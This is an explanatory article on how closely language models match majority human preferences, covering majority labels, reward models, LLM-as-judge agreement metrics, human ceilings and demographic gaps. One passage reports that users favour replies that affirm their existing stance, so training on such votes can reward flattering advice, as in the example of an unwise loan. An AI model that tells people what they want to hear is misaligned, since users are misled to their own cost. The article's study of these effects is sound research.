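# How closely language models match majority human preferences, from grammar to long-term advice

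## What does it mean for a language model to match majority preferences?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers build these models from very large collections of human writing, and people use them to correct sentences, write software, draft stories and get advice. Many of these requests have more than one possible answer, and people have views about which is better. A model matches majority preferences when it picks the answer that most people favour.

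Who counts as "most people" depends on whom the researchers asked and how they combined the votes into a single verdict. Researchers can also test a model in different roles, by having it recommend something, pick the better of two answers that someone else wrote, or predict what people will say. The model may match people in one role but not in another, so a figure such as "80% agreement with humans" means little unless the reader knows which role the researchers tested.

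Reclining a plane seat is a convenient example because pollsters have asked about it more than once. In YouGov's *Airplane Etiquette* (2024), a survey of 1,152 US adult citizens, 55% called reclining acceptable, 26% called it unacceptable and 20% were not sure.

### From many votes to one label

A majority preference is the option that more than half of a stated group choose. The consensus level is the share who choose the most popular option. With two options, it ranges from 50% (an even split) to 100%. Reclining has a narrow majority of 55% when people who were not sure are counted, and a larger one of 68% when they are left out.

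The majority preference also depends on how the options are worded. Henderson (2026) reports a later YouGov poll for the travel site The Points Guy, in which 51% of US adults said that reclining in economy is acceptable only if you check behind you first, 21% said it is fine any time after takeoff, and 10% said it is never acceptable. The first two groups together form a 72% majority that tolerates reclining, but the first group alone is a majority for a conditional rule that the 2024 question did not offer.

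AI researchers rarely have thousands of respondents per question. More often, a few raters judge each item and the researchers keep the most common answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the majority label is the one that at least two of three human coders chose. Models generally agreed more closely with that label than with the individual coders, because pooling the votes cancels some of each coder's quirks. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes the usual next step for items with two options, which is to record the winning answer as a "hard label" of 0 or 1.

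When an item's votes are reduced to a 0 or 1, a 51% majority and a 99% majority look the same, and a model loses the same mark for disagreeing with either. Small panels make this worse because their majority can differ from the population's. If a population is split 51 to 49, the majority of three randomly drawn raters will favor the population's minority choice 48.5% of the time. With a 99 to 1 split, that happens about three times in 10,000.

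Counting votes like this makes sense when each vote is an attempt to report a true label. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) treats the majority vote as an estimate of that label from fallible workers, and works out when no other method of combining their answers would make fewer errors. This approach suits deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, but it fits reclining badly because the 26% who object have not misperceived anything.

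Even on tasks that look factual, a majority label can hide real disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement persisted as more ratings came in and noise alone could not explain it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that smoothing disagreement away is also unfair because it silences minority perspectives, particularly on questions such as whether a remark is toxic.

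The label also omits the reasons behind the votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two collections of paired chatbot replies and found that raters disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The replies were 356 and 53 words long, and raters split over how much detail they wanted. Such factors, including length, complexity and vague prompts, influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements, while outright errors played a smaller part.

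### Recommending, judging and predicting

Suppose a passenger asks a language model, "Should I recline my seat on this flight?" The model replies with its own recommendation. If the reply is "Yes, but check behind you first", it matches the 51% majority in the 2026 poll.

Someone could also give the model the same question with two replies, one advising the passenger to check and then recline, the other advising against ever reclining, and ask which is better. This is a pairwise comparison, in which a person or a model picks the better of two options. A model that picks in place of a person is called an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, also describes judges that score a single reply, with or without a reference answer. An LLM judge matches the majority when it picks the reply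 that most human raters picked.

Finally, someone might ask the model what share of American adults think reclining is acceptable only if the passenger looks behind first. The correct answer is 51%, even if the model itself would advise every passenger to stay upright. Prediction differs from the other two roles because the question is about what people think, so it has a correct answer even when the topic is a matter of taste.

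Majority preferences can also depend on what people are asked. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave 200 people in five countries scenarios in which a local custom clashes with a personal preference, and asked them what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Participants in Brazil and India gave themselves more latitude than they thought the norm allowed, while those in the United States and South Africa gave themselves slightly less. A model's advice could therefore match what most people would do but not what most people think is appropriate, or the reverse.

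### How models come to favour one answer

A base model has learned only to predict text. It may answer a question or just continue writing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model responds with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

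An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good responses. They then usually train it on human preferences. In the standard method, which Lambert describes, they collect people's choices between pairs of replies, use those choices to train a reward model, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

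A reward model is a model that gives each reply a number. In the most common version, which goes by the name Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. The scores can therefore express a near tie, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave one reply a decisive lead even where the raters had split.

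### Matching in one role and missing in another

Models that are better at writing what people like are generally also better at recognising it. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models as writers and again as judges. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on a set of hard technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set, where 1 would mean identical order. Both rankings used another model, GPT-4o, as the standard instead of a human majority. The researchers also dropped more than half the test items because GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the replies, so the correlations cover only the cases where its verdict was stable.

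A single model can perform differently when it answers a question than when it judges answers. Zheng and colleagues found an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve by itself but misgraded when shown other models' answers. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the replies swapped, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) records a similar case with a newer model, Gemini 2.5, which produced an example to fit a list of attributes and then rejected it when asked to check it.

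In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models rate one another's work, the best writers were middling judges of fact, and the best judge of fact ranked near the middle as a writer. But on the benchmark's five subjective criteria, better writers also tended to be better judges. This is some reason to think that the gap between a model's writing and judging depends on what it has to judge, since spotting a false claim takes knowledge that writing a pleasing paragraph may not require.

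A model can be better than another at predicting what people do, yet give replies they like less. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted participants' responses better than the version developers had turned into an assistant, though the difference was small on average. Yet Zheng and colleagues observed that people often dislike a base model's replies to open-ended questions. Predictions can also be consistently wrong in one direction. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus overestimated how closely human choices follow a textbook model of rational choice.

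A last kind of mismatch concerns the size of the majority. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one. Claude 3 Opus described the distribution more accurately than it reproduced it, with an error of 0.23 when it stated percentages and 0.33 when it wrote out 30 sample answers as if drawn from the group.

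The same study included a simple benchmark that always gives each group's most popular answer, yet its error was 0.71, about twice that of spreading the answers evenly over all the options. Models' own recommendations somewhat resemble that benchmark's answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which compared the advice of 25 models with people's preferences, repeated answers from one model mostly agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, even on situations that divided people evenly.

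Whether this counts as a fault depends on how the model is used. A passenger who asks for advice wants one answer, so it would be strange for a model to tell 51% of passengers to check before reclining and 10% never to recline. But a researcher who uses the model in place of a survey needs it to reproduce that split.

### Objective and subjective questions

People often divide the tasks they give to models into objective and subjective ones. This distinction is most useful when it is based on what, apart from a vote, could settle a disagreement. People can settle a disagreement about code by running the program and checking whether it passes its tests. Grammar has shared rules, recorded in reference books, but they settle disagreements less firmly because they are conventions that ultimately depend on what speakers accept. Taste in poems, jokes or pictures has neither tests nor a rulebook,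 so if 60% of readers prefer one poem, the other 40% have not made a mistake.

Lambert makes a related distinction between training methods. Developers can reward a model for correct answers when a program can check them. They train on preferences to teach style and what he calls "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

These labels describe tendencies, and every domain contains easy and contested items. Programmers may disagree about which of two programs is easier to read even when both pass the same tests. English speakers who agree that "she go home" is wrong in standard English may argue about split infinitives. People can also largely agree on subjective questions. Nearly everyone prefers a fluent story to a page of garbled repetition. No test can settle the questions in the etiquette poll, but 86% of Americans told YouGov that it is unacceptable to let children play in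 the aisle. On leaving an overhead light on in a dark cabin, they split 38% to 36%, with no majority for either view.

People may want different things even when they use the same objective-sounding word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 free-text answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Of those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two replies cannot record.

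### Preferred, correct and good for the person

A majority can prefer the wrong answer. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. They estimated how often a reply would win if it beat its rival on one property and tied on everything else. A reply with fewer severe errors would win 63% of the time with human voters and 76% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Fewer minor errors gave no advantage with human voters (49%). The voters may not have noticed the minor errors or may not have cared about them, and the votes alone don't show which. Either way, a judge that marked down every error would be more accurate but would match the majority less often.

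People's preferences can also differ from what is good for them. In the 2024 airline poll, 47% said it was acceptable to unbuckle when the seatbelt light is off and 39% said it was not. A model that matches the larger group will tell a passenger that unbuckling is fine, which is accurate as a report on manners. But sudden turbulence can injure an unbuckled passenger, so the better advice may be to stay buckled.

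The gap is harder to see when the same person asks the question and votes on the replies. Li and colleagues found that users favoured replies that supported their existing stance and clearly disliked admissions of the model's limits. Someone who has decided to lend a large sum to an unreliable friend may well vote for a reply that supports the loan, then lose the money.

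## How is agreement with the majority measured, and what is the highest possible score?

Researchers usually start by counting matches. They give a model a set of questions, compare each answer with the majority label, and report the share that match:

raw agreement = number of matching answers / number of questions

Raw agreement is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the majority's answer, a formula that *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives for LLM judges. A model that picks the majority's answer on 80 of 100 questions scores 80%. Whether that is a good score depends on the human ceiling, the highest agreement that a perfect predictor of the majority could reach given how much the raters disagree. The ceiling could be close to 100% where nearly everyone agrees, which would make 80% a poor score, but it may be below 80% on questions that divide people.

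### Measures of agreement

If a model answers the same question many times, its answers form a distribution, just as people's do. Directional agreement counts a match when the model and the people lean to the same side. With h as the share of people who choose option A and m as the share of the model's answers that choose it, the rule is:

match if h and m are both above 50% or both below 50%

Agreement with the majority depends only on whether the model and most people favour the same option, regardless of how strongly either favours it. If 51% of people prefer A, a model that chooses A in 99% of its answers counts as a match, while one that chooses A in 49% counts as a miss, even though 49% is much closer to the human share.

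Raters can also agree by luck. Suppose two moderators each label 95% of comments harmless. Even if they handed out their labels at random, they would agree on 90.5% of comments (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa measures how much better than luck two raters do:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the moderators agree on 92% of comments, their kappa is only 0.16. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used kappa to compare 54 models with people on 1,994 items. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.801, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.806.

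Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for groups of any size, including groups in which some people skipped some items:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement among the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all their answers were shuffled at random. For star ratings, researchers can count one star versus five as a larger disagreement than one star versus two. Alpha measures how much of a group's answers reflects something its members share.

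Correcting for luck can produce odd results when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at 26 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-13B on which all the human raters agreed. People preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of them. Claude 3 Sonnet, as the judge, picked GPT-3.5 every time, so it matched people on 92%. But its alpha was −0.02, because a judge that always gives the same answer shows no ability to spot the exceptions. Another version of kappa, which treats both options as equally likely by luck, gave 0.85. The researchers prefer that version for finding out which chatbot is better overall, and alpha when the rare cases matter.

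When people rate items on a scale, researchers often average the ratings for each item and correlate the averages with the model's scores:

r = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The correlation measures whether the model gives higher scores to the items that people rate higher. It doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match, so a model that rates everything exactly one star too high still gets a perfect 1.

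The distributional gap compares shares directly. For one option it is the difference between h and m. Total variation distance extends it to any number of options by adding up the differences and halving the sum:

TV = ½ × (|h_1 − m_1| + |h_2 − m_2| + …)

With two options, the total variation distance equals the gap for either option. Both measure how well a model reproduces the way people split, and 0 is the best score.

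A model that always gives the majority answer scores badly on this measure whenever people disagree. If 90% of people choose A and the model always chooses A, the gap is 10 percentage points. If 60% choose A, it is 40 points. The model has perfect directional agreement in both cases. In general, the gap is one minus the consensus level, including for total variation with more than two options. A study could therefore find larger distributional gaps on moral dilemmas than on grammar simply because people disagree more about moral dilemmas.

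### Working out the human ceiling

If 90% of a population prefers option A to option B on every question in one domain, and 60% does in another, two randomly chosen people will agree more often in the first. They agree when both pick A or both pick B, which has probability c² + (1 − c)², where c is the consensus level, the share who prefer A. That probability is 82% in the first domain and 52% in the second.

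Suppose researchers ask three people about each question and record the majority answer. The chance that at least two of the three pick A is c³ + 3c²(1 − c), which is 97.2% in the first domain and 64.8% in the second. A model that always picks A matches the population's preference every time, but it gets only these scores because the panel's majority is sometimes B. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model is much better in the first domain.

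Larger panels raise the ceiling, and they help most where people disagree:

| People asked per question | Ceiling when 90% prefer A | Ceiling when 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 75.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 98% |

Real sets of questions mix easy and contested items, so the highest possible score is an average of the items' ceilings. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose, as expected, from 70% when the chatbots being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. Some of that rise may have come from GPT-4 judging more accurately, since large differences in quality are also easier for a model to detect.

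Small panels can also lead to wrong practical decisions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) simulated people rating whether a chatbot's output is acceptable. When only one person rated each output, the decision to allow or block it differed from the whole population's decision 30% of the time.

Correlations have a ceiling too. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived it for ratings of audio and video:

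highest r = √( V / (V + v/n) )

V measures how much the items' true averages differ, v measures how much individual ratings of the same item vary, and n is the number of ratings per item. If V is 0.5 and v is 1, the highest possible correlation is 0.58 with one rating per item, 0.85 with five and 0.96 with 25. The derivation assumes that each recording has a true quality and that the average rating approaches it as more people vote. The formula still works for poems, which may have no true quality, if V measures how much the whole population's average ratings would differ between poems.

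Researchers can estimate the ceiling from the ratings they already have. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates it for a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech recordings. The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.873 with the average ratings, against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392, against a ceiling of 0.701. Noisy ratings explain about half of the gap between 0.392 and a perfect 1, and the program's own errors explain the rest.

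### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

In the domain where 60% prefer A, a model that always picks A matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two random people match only 52% of the time. The model does better because it never takes the minority side. Similarly, a model can correlate better with a panel's average than a second panel does. Cumlin showed that the highest correlation a model can reach is roughly the square root of the correlation between two similar panels' averages, so if those averages correlate at 0.64, a perfect predictor could reach 0.80.

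An early, well-known result comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 closely matched the majority, but they had compared it with one randomly chosen person at a time. If two people agree 81% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a random person at most about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% suggests that it usually, but not always, sided with the majority.

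In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a newer study, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) found a wider difference between a model's agreement with the majority and two people's agreement with each other. They asked 288 people to compare arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person saw 10 pairs from a pool of 50 and picked the more persuasive argument in each. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. The alpha among the raters was 0.118, so they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

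The 16-point difference makes the model look better than it was, because the 72% compares the model with a pooled vote of about 58 people per pair, while the 56% compares one person with another. When two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person matches the majority up to 67% of the time, which reduces the model's lead to as little as 5 points. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the 72% runs from roughly 58% to 83%, too wide to tell whether GPT-5-mini was better than a typical person at finding the majority's choice.

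An overall score can hide a model's weakness on items where people agree. Elangovan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole dataset, the model's alpha with the majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among people. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was 0.83, against 1.00 for people. The model looked as reliable as a person overall because of the most contested items, where its alpha was 0.37, against 0.04 for people.

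For example, if two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero. An answer chosen by coin flip must match one of them, so it appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

The comparison on unanimous items is slightly biased against the model, because the researchers chose those items because all five people agreed on them. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with the other five on some of them. Still, Claude 3 Sonnet gave a different answer from all five people on 11% of these items, and a model's errors are easiest to identify in such cases.

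### Comparing a model with one more person

A fairer comparison tests the model and a person in the same way. Researchers set one rater aside, then measure how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining raters. They repeat this for every rater. This leave-one-rater-out method gives a baseline for what an ordinary person would score.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. For each item, the model wins or ties if it agrees with at least as many of the remaining raters as the excluded person does. The share of items on which this happens, averaged over all the excluded people, is the advantage probability:

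ρ = average over raters of P(model's agreement with the rest ≥ excluded rater's agreement with the rest)

The test also gives models some leeway because they are cheaper than people, and more leeway when the people are experts. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters, by a statistically significant margin. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompt. The exception was the MT-Bench data, on which GPT-4 had earlier seemed to match people.

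The advantage probability counts ties in the model's favour, so a score can look more impressive than it is. When there are only two options, the model ties whenever it makes the same choice as the excluded person. A coin flip would lose only if it differed from that person and most of the others made the same choice as that person. In the persuasion study, Bamberger and colleagues reported a score of 0.841 for GPT-5-mini, but the participants disagreed enough that a coin flip would have scored at least 0.66.

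The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate every item, which is often impractical. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a version without this requirement. They draw several human answers for each item, replace one with the model's answer, and recalculate the group's alpha. By default, the model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30. The mixed group's disagreement can then be at most 0.33, so its alpha must be at least 0.67.

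Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task. The researchers advise against using the test when the alpha among people is below 0.2, because people then share too little judgement for a model to preserve. The persuasion study's alpha of 0.118 is below that threshold.

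These tests suit researchers who want to know what most people think, but are less useful for finding out whether a model represents a range of views. Calderon and colleagues proved that a model that always gives the majority answer gets the highest possible advantage probability, 1, even if 40% of people hold the other view on every item.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

In most studies, raters must pick a single answer, even if they find several acceptable. Their choice then depends partly on how they break the tie. Suppose 30 out of 100 people accept only reply A, 20 accept only reply B, and 50 accept either. If 40 of those 50 choose B, it wins by 60 votes to 40. A model that recommends A then gets no credit, even though 80 people find A acceptable and only 70 find B acceptable.

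Guerdan and colleagues call such tasks indeterminate and recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They proved that researchers cannot recover this information when each rater picks only one option, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options include one for each combination of reasonable answers. On a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if raters choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

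How agreement is measured can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out ahead under the usual method, which counts matches with the majority label. But when the researchers allowed for raters who might have accepted more than one label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same allow-or-block decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

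This result depends on an assumption about how often raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The data did not record this, so the researchers tried several rates. At 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best judge, but at 30% Mistral Small overtook it. Only new ratings could show which ranking is right.

### Order and length

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order of the replies. Zheng and colleagues gave three models pairs of very similar replies, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdict changed, the models mostly favoured whichever reply came first. These models are old and such similar replies are hard to tell apart, but Liu and colleagues also had to discard many comparisons when they used GPT-4o in 2025, because the verdict changed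 with the order.

To correct for a model's bias toward replies in a particular position, researchers usually ask it twice, with the replies in both orders, and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the bias from individual verdicts, but leaving out the ties can then raise the measured agreement. GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans on MT-Bench covers only the cases in which it gave the same verdict in both orders and neither it nor the human judge called a tie.

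Length can also sway a judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 replies that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Length bias is hard to detect from agreement scores alone because people sometimes prefer longer replies too, so a judge that always picks the longer reply could match the majority quite often. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing replies of similar length.

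### Sampling answers or asking for percentages

To measure a distributional gap, researchers first need a distribution from the model. They can ask the model the same question many times, or get the same distribution by reading the probabilities it gives to each option. They can also ask it to write a series of answers as if it were sampling from a group of people, or to state the percentages directly.

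The score depends heavily on how researchers get the model's answers. In the survey test by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's total variation distance from people's real answers was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers. When the researchers used its internal probabilities, the distance was 0.550, worse than the 0.363 they got by treating every option as equally likely.

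Part of the error in the written-out answers is unavoidable, because even thirty answers drawn at random from the real survey would differ from the full results by 0.115 on average. This is the best average score a perfect sampler could achieve, so it serves as a benchmark in the same way that the human ceiling does for raw agreement.

The internal probabilities were inaccurate even when the model had all the information it needed. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were far from the ones in the prompt. But when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages, it came much closer.

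Stated percentages measure a model's predictions, while repeated answers to a plain request for advice measure its recommendations. A comparison between two models is therefore hard to interpret if the researchers used a different method for each. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed by 0.003 when both stated percentages, but switching from stated percentages to internal probabilities changed GPT-4's score by 0.321.

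## Whose majority is being matched?

Every measure in the previous section compares a model with a particular group of people. If researchers ask a different group, the same model can score very differently on the same questions.

### Experts and crowdworkers

SummEval is a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 programs produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Its creators found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings and published them separately. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used those ratings to test six LLM judges of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives correlations averaged over the four qualities.

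| Whose scores | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One expert, against the other two | 0.76 | – |
| One crowdworker, against the other four | – | 0.62 |
| All three experts together | – | 0.04 |

The largest model would look like a fairly good judge if compared only with the experts' ratings, and useless if compared only with the crowdworkers'. A stronger model would probably not have matched the crowdworkers any better. From the smallest model to the largest, which is 64 times bigger, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts also predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did.

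The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, so they weren't answering at random, but they seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated. Which program wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. Which article was summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, against about 6% by chance. So they were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, though we can't tell from the data what it was.

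Ratings are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. If five people rated summaries by how much they cared about the news story, they might agree closely, but their ratings would not help find the best summariser. Researchers calculate the human ceiling from consistency alone, so it cannot reveal this problem. For coherence, the ceiling was 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers, so both sets of ratings looked like sound targets.

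This result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. The experts also rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, independently. Some of the difference may therefore come from the procedure rather than expertise. Narayanan also warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation programs quite differently. Grammar researchers face a similar choice between linguists and lay speakers.

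### Demographic groups

Researchers disagree about whether models match some demographic groups better than others. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people and models label text as toxic, offensive or polite.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual raters in four datasets, using three prompts for each, and found little difference in how closely the models agreed with different demographic groups. On a scale where 0.5 means a model favours neither of two groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The favoured group also changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the two toxicity datasets.

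The best predictor by far of whether a model would match a given rater was how much people disagreed about the text, followed by the choice of model and prompt. Some of this is arithmetic, because the highest match rate any answer could reach is lower where raters disagree.

Putting all non-white raters in one group can hide differences between them. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) kept the groups separate when they analysed one of the same toxicity datasets in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*. GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.66 with White raters' average, 0.65 with Asian raters' and 0.41 with Black raters'. Across five datasets with about 220,000 human labels, most demographic gaps disappeared or changed direction from one dataset to another. Only the gap between White and Black raters appeared in all five.

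Group size may explain part of that gap. Black raters were a minority in every dataset, and an average over fewer people is noisier, which limits how closely a model can match it. But Alipour and colleagues also compared the models with individual raters, which avoids this problem. After they accounted for other factors, the odds of a match were still about 11% lower for a Black rater than for a White one. Those other factors, such as how hard a text was to label and how readily a rater took offence, explained far more of the variation than race and gender did.

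*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found the same gap with a measure that compares the full spread of ratings. The researchers tested 23 models on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of social media posts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, base models scored an average of 0.089 higher with White raters than with Black raters, and instruction-tuned models scored 0.047 higher. The models also matched college-educated raters best, but matched men and women equally well. The racial gaps shrank when the researchers balanced the number of raters per group, though instruction-tuned models still matched White raters best.

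Telling models whose views to represent did not fix this in two studies. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black rater, the models matched Black raters less well than they had without the instruction. The models exaggerated a real difference in offensiveness ratings. Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the overall average on a 0-to-1 scale, but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found that reward models matched several demographic groups poorly and that prompting alone did not solve the problem.

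The evidence for a gap between White and Black raters is therefore fairly strong, at least for offensive language in English. The gap is small compared with the effect of choosing texts that people disagree about, so it is easy to miss in a study of overall agreement.

Age may matter more when people choose between chatbots. For the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through the research recruitment company Prolific. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice, then picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers used these choices to rank 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

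Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places. But this also applies to comparisons by ethnicity and politics, so the close rankings do not easily explain why age had the largest effect.

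HUMAINE measured which models people prefer, not whether any model's judgements match theirs. Its results still matter for LLM judges, because a judge that produces a single ranking cannot match both younger and older people where their rankings differ. In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters, while base models were generally closest to the oldest.

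### Predicting what a group thinks

A model that doesn't share a group's views may still be able to predict them. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call an online comment toxic. They compared the predictions with each group's own ratings of 120 comments. Each comment had at least 50 ratings from women, at least 50 from men, and about 15 from non-binary people.

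A single GPT model's prediction was more accurate than a single person's for all three groups, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's opinions, the model's prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct ratings.

This may seem odd, since women know their own opinions. But one woman's opinion is a poor estimate of what share of women agree with her. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. A single woman answers yes or no, which amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, and her average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always predicts 75% is wrong every time, but its squared error is only 0.15² = 0.0225. In general, one prediction from a model beats one direct rating when:

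bias² + variance of the model's predictions < variance of opinion within the group

The average of k women's ratings has an error of 0.24/k, so it would take 11 women to beat the model in this example. If 97% of women find the comment toxic, one woman's error is only 0.029, and the model has little or no advantage. Models are therefore most useful for this purpose when people disagree. When a model's prediction differs from a three-person panel's result, the panel may also be further from the population's view than the model is.

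In a second dataset, on whether chatbot replies are safe, the models' errors generally grew for less common groups. They also grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

Models can also predict a group's average well while poorly predicting how that group differs from others. Amin and colleagues looked at which comments men and non-binary people rated differently. People's predictions correlated at 0.31 with the real differences, but for three of the stronger models the correlation was below 0.08. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people.

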